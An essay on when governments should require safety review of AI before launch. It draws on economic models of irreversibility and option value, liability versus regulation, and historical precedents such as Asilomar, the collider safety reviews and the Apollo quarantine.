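Casper and colleagues base their objection, that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to gather, partly on history. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they write that industries promoted biased research and told the public it was too soon to act in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote three such pleas without naming the sources, to show how similar they sound. The sources are a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. They also cite S. J. Green, who called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company cast doubt on the dangers of smoking and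 later turned against it.

The parallels with AI are weaker than they look. By 1965 doctors had years of data on smokers who had fallen ill, and the tobacco companies were obscuring harm that had already happened. Much of the harm that people fear from AI has not happened. The ozone layer is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage first and their prediction led people to look for it. Similar wording is weak evidence of dishonesty, since someone who honestly wants more evidence would use the same words. The four disputes are also all cases in which the warnings turned out to be right.

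Their account of how the evidence becomes lopsided doesn't depend on these comparisons. Researchers study what they can measure, and it is easier to catch a model insulting a group of people than subtly associating that group with worse jobs. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that their authors mostly valued performance and seldom mentioned users' rights. Most academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or taken their money. All this affects which questions get answered, though it doesn't make the published findings false.

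The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules that produce information.

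The proposal has fifteen steps. A government would found an institute to study risks and test systems, and developers would register their most capable models with it, whether or not they planned to release them. Most of the other steps would require developers to document each model's purpose, their own risk assessment and an independent one, plans for reducing the risks, security measures, the computing power used, and how to shut the system down, and to file regular reports after release. Officials would see all of these documents, and the public would see an edited version. Developers would also report serious incidents and label what their models generate, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare one company's documents with its competitors', so that a careless developer would stand out. As of February 2025, the European Union had adopted fourteen of the fifteen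 steps at least in part, while Britain and Canada had only the institute.

A mistake in a registration rule does little harm. If a government sets a training-cost threshold badly, requiring registration above it makes some harmless companies fill in forms, while banning models above it deprives the public of useful products. Casper and colleagues also address the worry that reporting leads to heavier regulation later. They say it may, but only if the reports persuade lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from its own information. This is a good answer to people who fear what the evidence might lead to, but a weaker one to people who fear that an agency will want more power whatever the reports contain.

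The reports may also be of limited use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release poorly predict what happens afterwards. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard benchmarks. A duty to test could therefore give reviewers false reassurance. The problem is smaller for incident reports and monitoring after release, which record what people experienced. The evaluation gap is also a reason to let reviewers develop better tests before anyone relies on the results to approve a launch.

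### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. Their report, which had more than 100 expert contributors, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, makes no policy recommendations.

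According to the report, developers' secrecy and gaps in the science cause the dilemma. Competition and slow institutions make it worse, and they would remain a problem even if the evidence were good. A major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month.

The dilemma is sharpest for measures that restrict something. A duty to report is a fairly small burden if the danger proves imaginary, and it brings evidence sooner if the danger is real. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to adopt measures of this kind, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too soon to tell how useful they will be. A power to block launches still poses the dilemma, because blocking a harmless project forfeits its benefits, while the harm from failing to block a dangerous one may be irreversible.

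### Harm that cannot be undone

People learned to build safer bridges and aircraft partly from disasters. This works only if the disaster is small enough to survive and somebody can change the design afterwards. A run of successes is little proof that a design is safe. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that those flights helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. NASA could still investigate afterwards and fly other shuttles.

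Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay may have irreversible consequences. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to apply this principle to the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They say that most of the experts who warn of this risk think its probability is unclear and therefore can't dismiss it. They don't claim that extinction is likely. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

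Smaller harms can be permanent too. Some developers release open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own computers. A developer can't recall such a model, and users can strip out its safeguards fairly easily. As with the liftoff of Varda's capsule, a reviewer who finds a fault the day after release can do very little about it.

The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that it has no limit. Someone can describe a permanent catastrophe that almost any new technology might cause, and blocking a project can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a delayed medicine arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the principle for AI in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They say there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from AGI. The principle is meant for situations where such data is missing, but it doesn't specify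 how much to give up for safety. Economists try to answer that question more exactly with models of irreversible harm.

A plausible route to permanent harm is still the best reason for a veto. Information that arrives after an irreversible launch comes too late to change the decision, and a reviewer who can only advise can't stop a developer who ignores the advice. This is a reason to block particular projects, and even strong supporters of regulation apply it narrowly. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to consider gathering more information about AI development immediately. But they thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and milder measures look inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of that time could be an excessive burden.

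A legislature can pass a law in advance that lets the government block a project only if it meets a stated threshold. One reason to do this before the first such project appears is that putting a law in place takes time, just as building a team of reviewers does. Without such a law, the government has to rely on requests like the one the US made about GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to that request, but if it had refused, officials would have had to search for an existing power that fitted the case, as they did when they applied export controls to Mythos.

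## What do economic models say about waiting?

Economists have worked for half a century on how much benefit a society should give up for safety. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop wild land that can't be restored when nobody knows how much people will later value it as wilderness. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that a positive expected value isn't enough to justify an irreversible step now if waiting would bring better information.

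A project passes the ordinary test if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. This leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better information, which is lost by going ahead now. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value in the environmental literature. The OECD notes that it arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If a step is reversible, people can take it now and undo it later, and if they will learn nothing more, waiting won't improve the decision. The argument holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome, so it doesn't depend on a fear of risk.

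### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields $10 billion per period for two periods and has a 10% chance of causing a $150 billion loss. Launching it now brings in $20 billion and carries an expected loss of $15 billion, for an expected net gain of $5 billion. It would therefore pass the ordinary cost-benefit test.

Suppose a reviewer could spend the first period finding out for certain whether the technology is dangerous. Waiting gives up the 10 that the technology would have earned in that period. There is a 90% chance that the technology is safe and earns 10 in the second period. If it is dangerous, nobody launches it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, nearly twice as much as launching now.

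Real reviewers miss things. Let s be the share of dangerous technologies that the reviewer catches. A dangerous one that gets through earns 10 and costs 150, a net loss of 140, and the chance of this is 0.1 × (1 − s). Waiting is then worth

9 − 14(1 − s)

which beats 5 only when s is above about 0.71. A reviewer who catches 60% of the dangerous cases makes waiting worth 3.4, so it would be better to launch at once. A reviewer who catches none makes it worth −5.

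The required catch rate is so high because the review uses up half the technology's useful life. If the reviewer can finish while the developer is still building, the first period isn't lost. Launching after such a review is worth 18 − 13(1 − s), which is more than 5 for any catch rate above zero. A perfect review would be worth 18, compared with 9 if it started on the day the product was ready. The outcome is worse if no reviewer exists and setting one up takes a whole period. The wait then produces no information, and a blind launch in the second period is worth −5, so the best remaining choice is to abandon the technology, which is worth 0.

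The risk also has to be large enough to justify waiting a period. With these payoffs, the chance of disaster must be above about 7%. If it were 1% instead of 10%, launching now would be worth 18.5 and waiting for a perfect review only 9.9. This partly answers the complaint that precaution has no limit, because option value doesn't justify delaying a project over every conceivable danger. But the calculation requires an estimate of the probability, which may be the hardest number to get for a new technology.

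The example so far also assumes that the reviewer never rejects a safe project and that money next period is worth as much as money now. If the reviewer catches every dangerous technology, waiting is still better than launching at once even if they reject up to 44% of the safe ones. Discounting matters more if the loss would fall in the second period. Waiting for a perfect review is then better only if a payment next period is worth at least 71% of the same payment today. At an interest rate of 4% a year, a one-year wait easily meets that condition, but a ten-year wait does not.

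### Safety rules can be hard to undo too

Governments can also commit to a safety rule too early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. But a policy also imposes costs that people can't recover, such as the cost of equipment a power company has to install to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait until the need is clearer.

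In one of his examples, a government can spend $2 billion to end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of harm annually. If that figure were certain not to change, by his formulas the policy would be worth adopting at anything above $16, and adopting it now would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the harm per ton fluctuates unpredictably, with a volatility of 20% a year. The option to adopt the policy later is then worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the harm reaches $32 a ton, or almost $60 if the volatility is 40%. More uncertainty means a longer wait, roughly the opposite of what supporters of the precautionary principle would advise.

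This result comes from the way pollution builds up. Adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while waiting another month adds only another month's emissions. But a dangerous launch can do all its harm at once, so a short delay in adopting the rule could forfeit the rule's entire benefit. Permanence also lowers the threshold for action in Pindyck's framework. In another of his calculations, the government should act when the stock of pollutant reaches about 13 million tons if 2% of it disappears each year, but at about 7 million tons if none does.

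Pindyck concedes that treating a policy as completely irreversible may be extreme. But Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than the permanence of the environmental damage does.

Whether to wait before introducing a safety review measure depends largely on how hard the measure would be to undo. A government can stop paying a team of testers next year, and the Trump administration had little trouble changing the name and purpose of the AI Safety Institute. A licensing system is a bigger commitment, because companies that already hold licences may want to keep the system. Pindyck cites work by the economist Charles Kolstad, who found that temporary cuts in greenhouse gas emissions were better than permanent ones while people were still learning about the damage. An expiry date would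 make an early licensing law less risky in the same way, provided the legislature was willing to let the law lapse.

### When knowledge comes with time

Waiting makes sense only if it teaches people something, and economists have modelled that learning in different ways. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) present the best-known model of this kind that bears on AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster at some unknown date. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and they suffer damage every year from then on. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable.

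In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people think a disaster less likely the longer they go without one. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while nothing happens. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the yearly gain outweighs the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance that disaster strikes soon, the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology, and the damage it would then suffer.

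Acemoglu and Lensman's "Regulating Transformative Technologies" concludes that society should adopt a new technology gradually, starting where the potential damage is smallest, and speed up as confidence grows. In its numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, half the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the yearly damage is between one and five times what a sector produces. Adoption across all sectors should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

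Economic models can imply that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage it could do is large. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress means more potential damage. The other is that when a technology improves quickly, most of its value lies in the distant future, so a few years of delay lose relatively little of it. Where the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

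The long delays also result partly from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. With 2.6% growth, their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years, by which time the new technology is only 11% better. A technology that was already much more productive would be worth adopting sooner. The 20% chance of disaster is also a loose guess. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the median answer AI researchers had given to a survey question about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and they admit that all these numbers are hugely uncertain.

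The assumption that matters most for the timing of review is that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for dangers that show up in a laboratory, such as a model's skill at finding security flaws, but less plausible for one of their own examples, in which schools adopt chatbots that turn out to harm learning and nobody can get rid of them. It is hard to see how anyone would discover that harm before some pupils had used the chatbots.

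In these models, companies left alone adopt a new technology too fast, because part of the damage falls on other people. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, disinformation written by AI could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors requires less knowledge, though the regulator still has to know which sectors those are.

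### When knowledge comes from use

Gans (2024) builds on this model but considers the case where people learn whether the technology is safe only if somebody adopts it. A total ban then has no option value, because it prevents this learning.

A small trial may help, depending on how the harm would occur. In the worked example, suppose the developer first launches at a tenth of full scale and the trial reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous. If the harm is proportional to the scale, the trial earns 1, has an expected loss of 1.5 and leads to a safe launch worth 9 on average. The total is 8.5, almost as good as a perfect review before launch. But if even a small trial can cause the whole loss of 150, as the escape of a single dangerous virus might, the same plan is worth −5. A trial on a few thousand users could therefore be a good way to study how a chatbot affects them, but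 using one to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons could be reckless.

Another difficulty is that the developer usually sees the results first. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer who learns privately while building a technology that nobody can unlearn. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether there is anything to learn. Whether the technology looks safe or dangerous, the developer would go at least as far as the regulator would like and often further, perhaps because some of the harm would fall on others. Since the regulator can't put odds on what the developer will learn or when, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case.

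The proposed policy is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development, and a hard limit on how far development may go. Below that limit, the regulator can let the developer decide whether to continue. Because the developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, any news bad enough to make the developer stop would make the regulator want to stop too. A tax that rose with each step of development would distort the developer's decision.

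The hard limit deals with the opposite problem. A developer who sees no disaster for a long time may grow just confident enough to keep going, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and show that it can lead to arbitrarily large losses under a tax without a hard limit. They expect it for dangers that are rare and come all at once, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. The engineers of the space shuttle Challenger seem to have had this kind of confidence.

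These results depend on judging a policy by its worst case, so a very unlikely way of learning counts as much as a likely one. That can make a regulator too strict if the unlikely case never happens. Where the limit should be also depends on what the regulator believes, and a regulator who learns nothing has no grounds for moving it. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that holding up progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy", so they recommend a limit that changes as the regulator learns. They take this as a sign of how important expertise is in regulation. In the dispute about timing, this supports hiring people who can study a technology long before anyone has to decide how far it may go.

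Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines the two kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The company learns from both use and time, and some facts take both to discover. For example, a side effect may become visible only after the technology has been used at a given scale for long enough.

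The best policy is again a cap, which the regulator sets for each period based on what it has learned. The cap is how far the regulator would go if it ran the technology itself. The company may move as it likes below the cap and pays no tax. A company that goes more slowly can still stop if bad news arrives, and Koh and Sanguanmoo, who call the policy an adaptive speed limit, prove that society can expect to do at least as well as under the regulator's own plan. Because nobody can reverse the technology, the cap never falls, and the worst news can only stop it from rising.

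They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would still want to carry out later, whatever the company had done in the meantime. This is useful because officials often struggle to follow through on threats. If a company expects the government to give in once its product is popular, it has little reason to slow down.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, and that the company knows at least as much as the regulator. They also assume the regulator can see how far the company has gone and stop it there. They leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them, which is much of what people dispute about independent review. A cap on the number of users would be fairly easy to check, but a cap on how a company uses a model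 internally would be much harder.

They briefly apply their argument to the 2023 open letter in which prominent people urged a pause in the largest AI experiments. With hindsight, they think the call was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The second reason is a good example of learning from use. The first is weaker than it sounds, because in the worked example waiting for a good reviewer is still the better choice even though nine out of ten immediate launches turn out well. A few years without a disaster could also produce the weak optimism that Koh and Sanguanmoo warn about in their earlier work.

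### When to rely on liability instead

All these models assume that developers don't bear the full cost of the harm they might do. If they did bear it, they would have good reason to wait without anyone ordering them to. Suppose the developer in the worked example keeps all the profits, knows about the 10% risk and would have to pay the whole 150. It would compare 5 with 9, as society would, and pay for a review itself.

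Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things that determine whether liability for harm works better than safety rules made in advance: whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

The formal version is in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the company to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company with assets y can't pay more than y, and victims sue only with probability q, so the company minimises

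x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

If q is below one or y is below h, the company spends too little on care. If the developer in the worked example has assets of only 50, for instance, its expected payment is 5 instead of 15. Launching at once is still worth only 5 to society, but it is now worth 15 to the developer, so the developer launches. It will do so whenever its assets are below 110. A developer that could pay the full 150 would also launch if it thought the chance of a successful lawsuit was less than about 73%.

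Insurance like the kind launch operators carry can help with the first problem, but not much when the harm is larger than any insurer would cover. The second problem arises when victims can't trace a harm to its source, or when the harm is spread so thinly that nobody has enough reason to sue. Shavell gives health and environmental risks as examples.

Companies usually know their own circumstances better than a regulator does. This favours liability, because the prospect of paying damages makes them use that knowledge. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell companies apart and must set one standard for all of them, so safer-than-average companies spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. But in an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the general level of risk that the companies don't, which can make regulation the better choice. A reviewer who has tested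 AI models from several developers might have such knowledge. Pre-launch review can also avoid some of the problems of a single standard, because the reviewer looks at each project separately and can ask more of the dangerous ones, provided the reviewer can tell which those are.

Liability also costs less to enforce than regulation. Shavell (2012) notes that courts examine a company's behaviour only after harm occurs, while regulators check compliance whether or not it does. This saves a lot of work when accidents are common and small, but it is a poor reason to rely on courts for a rare disaster that no developer could pay for.

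The threat of lawsuits can discourage innovation before anything goes wrong. Gans cites a study of medical implants by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) explain that this can happen because courts make mistakes, and a company that can't predict what a court will decide may stay out of a useful line of business. Clear safety standards, set in advance and based on information about how risky each company is, can therefore encourage innovation. They argue that in some cases a company that meets the standards should be free from all liability. This would be dangerous if the standards were poor, since the company would have no reason to deal with a risk that the regulator had overlooked.

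Shavell finds that using regulation and liability together is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, because the threat of damages makes many of the riskier companies do more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing only if companies have so little to lose, or are so unlikely to be sued, that none of them would go beyond the standard.

A government can check some of these conditions long before a dangerous project is ready. It can compare the harm people fear with what developers and their insurers could pay, and consider whether victims would know whom to sue. After a cyberattack carried out with an open-weight model, for instance, the victims might never find out which model the attacker used.

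## What happened where review came before any harm?

Molecular biologists, particle physicists and NASA each arranged a safety review of something new before it had hurt anyone. The feared disasters never happened, but they might not have happened even without the reviews, so it's hard to say whether the reviews worked. We also can't estimate how often early warnings are wrong from three famous cases. However, the records show whether the reviewers found real faults, whether anyone acted on them, and what the reviews cost.

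### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she mentioned this at a summer course, Robert Pollack, who ran it, feared that escaped bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He told Berg that the experiment had to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), but Mertz dropped the plan. By 1973, when John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria, the worry extended beyond one student's project.

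On 26 July 1974, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to pause two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

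About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with some lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Most agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on the way out and lower air pressure than outside, so that air would leak in rather than out. Some experiments had to wait, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

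The meeting also produced the idea of breeding bacteria too feeble to survive outside a laboratory, which Berg and colleagues thought might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They acknowledged that little was known about how long ordinary laboratory bacteria survived in the wild, and they asked for research to find out. They also wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as estimates of the risk improved.

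The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 for the research it funded, and relaxed them in stages from 1979. By then, NIH scientists had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, given the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

People still disagree about this episode. Some admire the scientists for acting responsibly and loosening the rules once they knew more, while others think the fear was misplaced. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. I don't think the two views conflict as much as they seem to.

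The fear was probably misplaced for most of these experiments, since laboratories still do them with far less protection and no known outbreak. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and some of the evidence exists only because the people who raised the alarm asked for it. The safety record is weaker evidence about the experiments that the Asilomar conference deferred, because laboratories still handle toxin genes and dangerous germs with great care.

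It helped that the rules were NIH guidelines. Towns, states and Congress all debated bills to govern the research, but Congress never passed one, so the NIH could relax its rules without waiting for a new law.

The formal pause stopped two types of experiment for seven months, though the public quarrel went on for years. The pause also made it less clear who had invented what. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and claimed that a patent would help control the technology's safe use. Yi finds little evidence that anyone controlled it effectively in the commercial races that followed. In the race to clone the gene for insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of Asilomar.

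The reviewers were hardly independent, since leaders of the field helped organise the meeting. Critics complain that they treated the matter as technical and left out the wider ethical questions and most of the people the technology might affect. But insiders were better placed to object early. Pollack could do so in 1971 only because he understood an experiment that hardly anyone outside the field had heard of.

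### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader of a science magazine asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that might turn whatever it touched into more of itself, until the Earth became a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek called such a disaster implausible. The press reported the story anyway, and Brookhaven's director asked him and three other physicists for a report, which they finished that September.

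Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain in the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a disaster would require four unlikely conditions at once. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter. A collision would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would need a negative charge, because a positive one would repel atomic nuclei. They saw no reason to delay the machine.

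Physicists also had an argument that relied less on theory. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied it to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine that the European laboratory CERN was finishing near Geneva:

1. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. Some of them hit the Earth with more energy than an LHC collision releases.
2. More than 3 × 10²² of these have struck the Earth since it formed. Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.
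3. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has been through about a billion.
4. Both are still here, so collisions of this kind are very unlikely to destroy a planet or a star.

The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. Two beams that collide head-on can leave their products almost at rest, so a black hole made in a collider might stay and grow. Ellis and colleagues reply that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth however fast it began. An uncharged one might not, but it would stop inside a much denser white dwarf or neutron star, and those stars have survived too.

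For RHIC the gap was harder to close. A strangelet made on the Moon's surface might break up before it came to rest, so the Moon's survival might not be evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would drift until a new star swept them up and was destroyed, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. But a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second and decayed before any star formed could be dangerous on Earth without causing such explosions. Jaffe and colleagues thought this highly contrived, but they admitted that under such worst-case assumptions observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit, and they turned to theory.

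They handled the numbers worse than the physics. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) recounts that the original report described a risk of up to one in 5,000, under one set of assumptions, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In *Will Relativistic Heavy-Ion Colliders Destroy Our Planet?*, three theorists at CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), put the risk below about one in 500 million a year and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the yearly risk were exactly one in 500 million, the chance of losing the planet over 500 million years would be about 63%.

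The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent spotted both mistakes, and the Brookhaven group revised its paper and thanked him. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent points out that even the CERN group's limit of one in 50 million over RHIC's whole lifetime still allows an expected 120 deaths. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before anybody built the machine.

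### When the calculation may be wrong

A report that gives a risk of one in a billion really gives the risk if its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that disaster follows if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all the risk lies in the possibility that the report is wrong.

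One chance in a thousand of a mistake is a reasonable estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals get. The CERN group's argument about RHIC took some 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Physicists have also been badly wrong when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

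The safety argument for RHIC had a flaw. Anyone who can look at the evidence must live on a planet that survived, so we would see a surviving Earth even if planet-destroying disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still put the yearly risk below one in a trillion, so the reviewers' conclusion held even though they had missed something important.

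The weak point in the formula is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed safety argument doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody knows what number to use. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example would be only about two in a billion. They thought the people running the experiment should have to argue for a low figure. If there were one chance in 10,000 that the LHC's safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000.

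It may still be possible to show that something is safe. Independent arguments help, because all of them would have to fail for the case to fail. The main study of black holes at the LHC gave three: black holes should evaporate, any that didn't should keep a charge and so stop inside the Earth, and dense stars have survived in any case. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but didn't think the safety report should be the last word.

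### Who reviewed the colliders

The reviewers worked for the laboratories or had reason to want the machines to run. According to Johnson, three of the four people who wrote the Brookhaven report planned to do experiments at RHIC. CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, which raised the same fear of strangelets. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN, whose management had commissioned it. Johnson thinks it would be a huge scandal if a drug company relied on a safety panel like that.

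The usual defence, that physicists live on the Earth too, rules out recklessness about a large risk, but people who have devoted their careers to a machine may accept a small risk that others would refuse. The harder problem was that few people outside the field could check the work. Kent and others wanted a second team assigned to look for danger, which would have helped even if its members were also physicists.

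These reviewers advised the laboratories but could not stop anything, and by 2008 CERN had a machine that cost about $10 billion. Opponents sued in Hawaii, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The reviews cost very little and delayed nobody. They improved the safety arguments, mostly after outsiders had complained. Years of safe running since then show that the risk was not large, but not that it was acceptably small, because a gamble with a one in 5,000 chance of disaster would also nearly always turn out well.

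### The Apollo quarantine

NASA had a reviewer with more outside members and much more time. In July 1964, five years before the first Moon landing, a conference of scientists and officials concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon and recommended isolating returning astronauts for at least three weeks. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination followed in January 1966. It included the departments responsible for health, agriculture and wildlife, and the National Academy of Sciences, though NASA held nine of the 17 seats.

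The committee helped set the requirements for a special laboratory in Houston, where the astronauts and the rocks would stay behind biological barriers. The National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* records that a House subcommittee first refused the $9.1 million NASA wanted, then relented, and that the Senate committee cut the sum to $8.1 million. The building opened in June 1967. Its staff had to follow a 547-page protocol.

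Two years later the laboratory still wasn't ready. In February 1969 experts from the regulatory agencies found broken equipment, too few technicians and poor procedures for biological testing. The vacuum chamber for opening the sample boxes broke down repeatedly during a month-long rehearsal in March. Technical staff thought the June rehearsal went no better, but a senior NASA manager who was temporarily in charge called it a success and certified the laboratory.

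The worst gaps in containment were outside the building. NASA had planned to lift the capsule onto a ship with the crew still inside, but in October 1966 it found that no American aircraft carrier had a crane that could do this in high seas. The astronauts would have to climb out in the ocean. The committee accepted this because filters would clean the cabin air on the way home. In April 1968 it raised the matter again because moon dust would get into the cabin and could escape when the hatch opened, but by then NASA was committed to its plan. The capsule would also release air during its descent, and NASA rejected a filter for it because the filter would weigh 30 pounds.

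The rules allowed staff to break quarantine to save a life, for example if an astronaut needed treatment the laboratory couldn't give. This was humane, but it meant an astronaut who became gravely ill, perhaps from a lunar germ, might go to an ordinary hospital. After Apollo 12, 11 people went into quarantine because a cut glove had exposed them to lunar material, but others who had been exposed left before the guards arrived.

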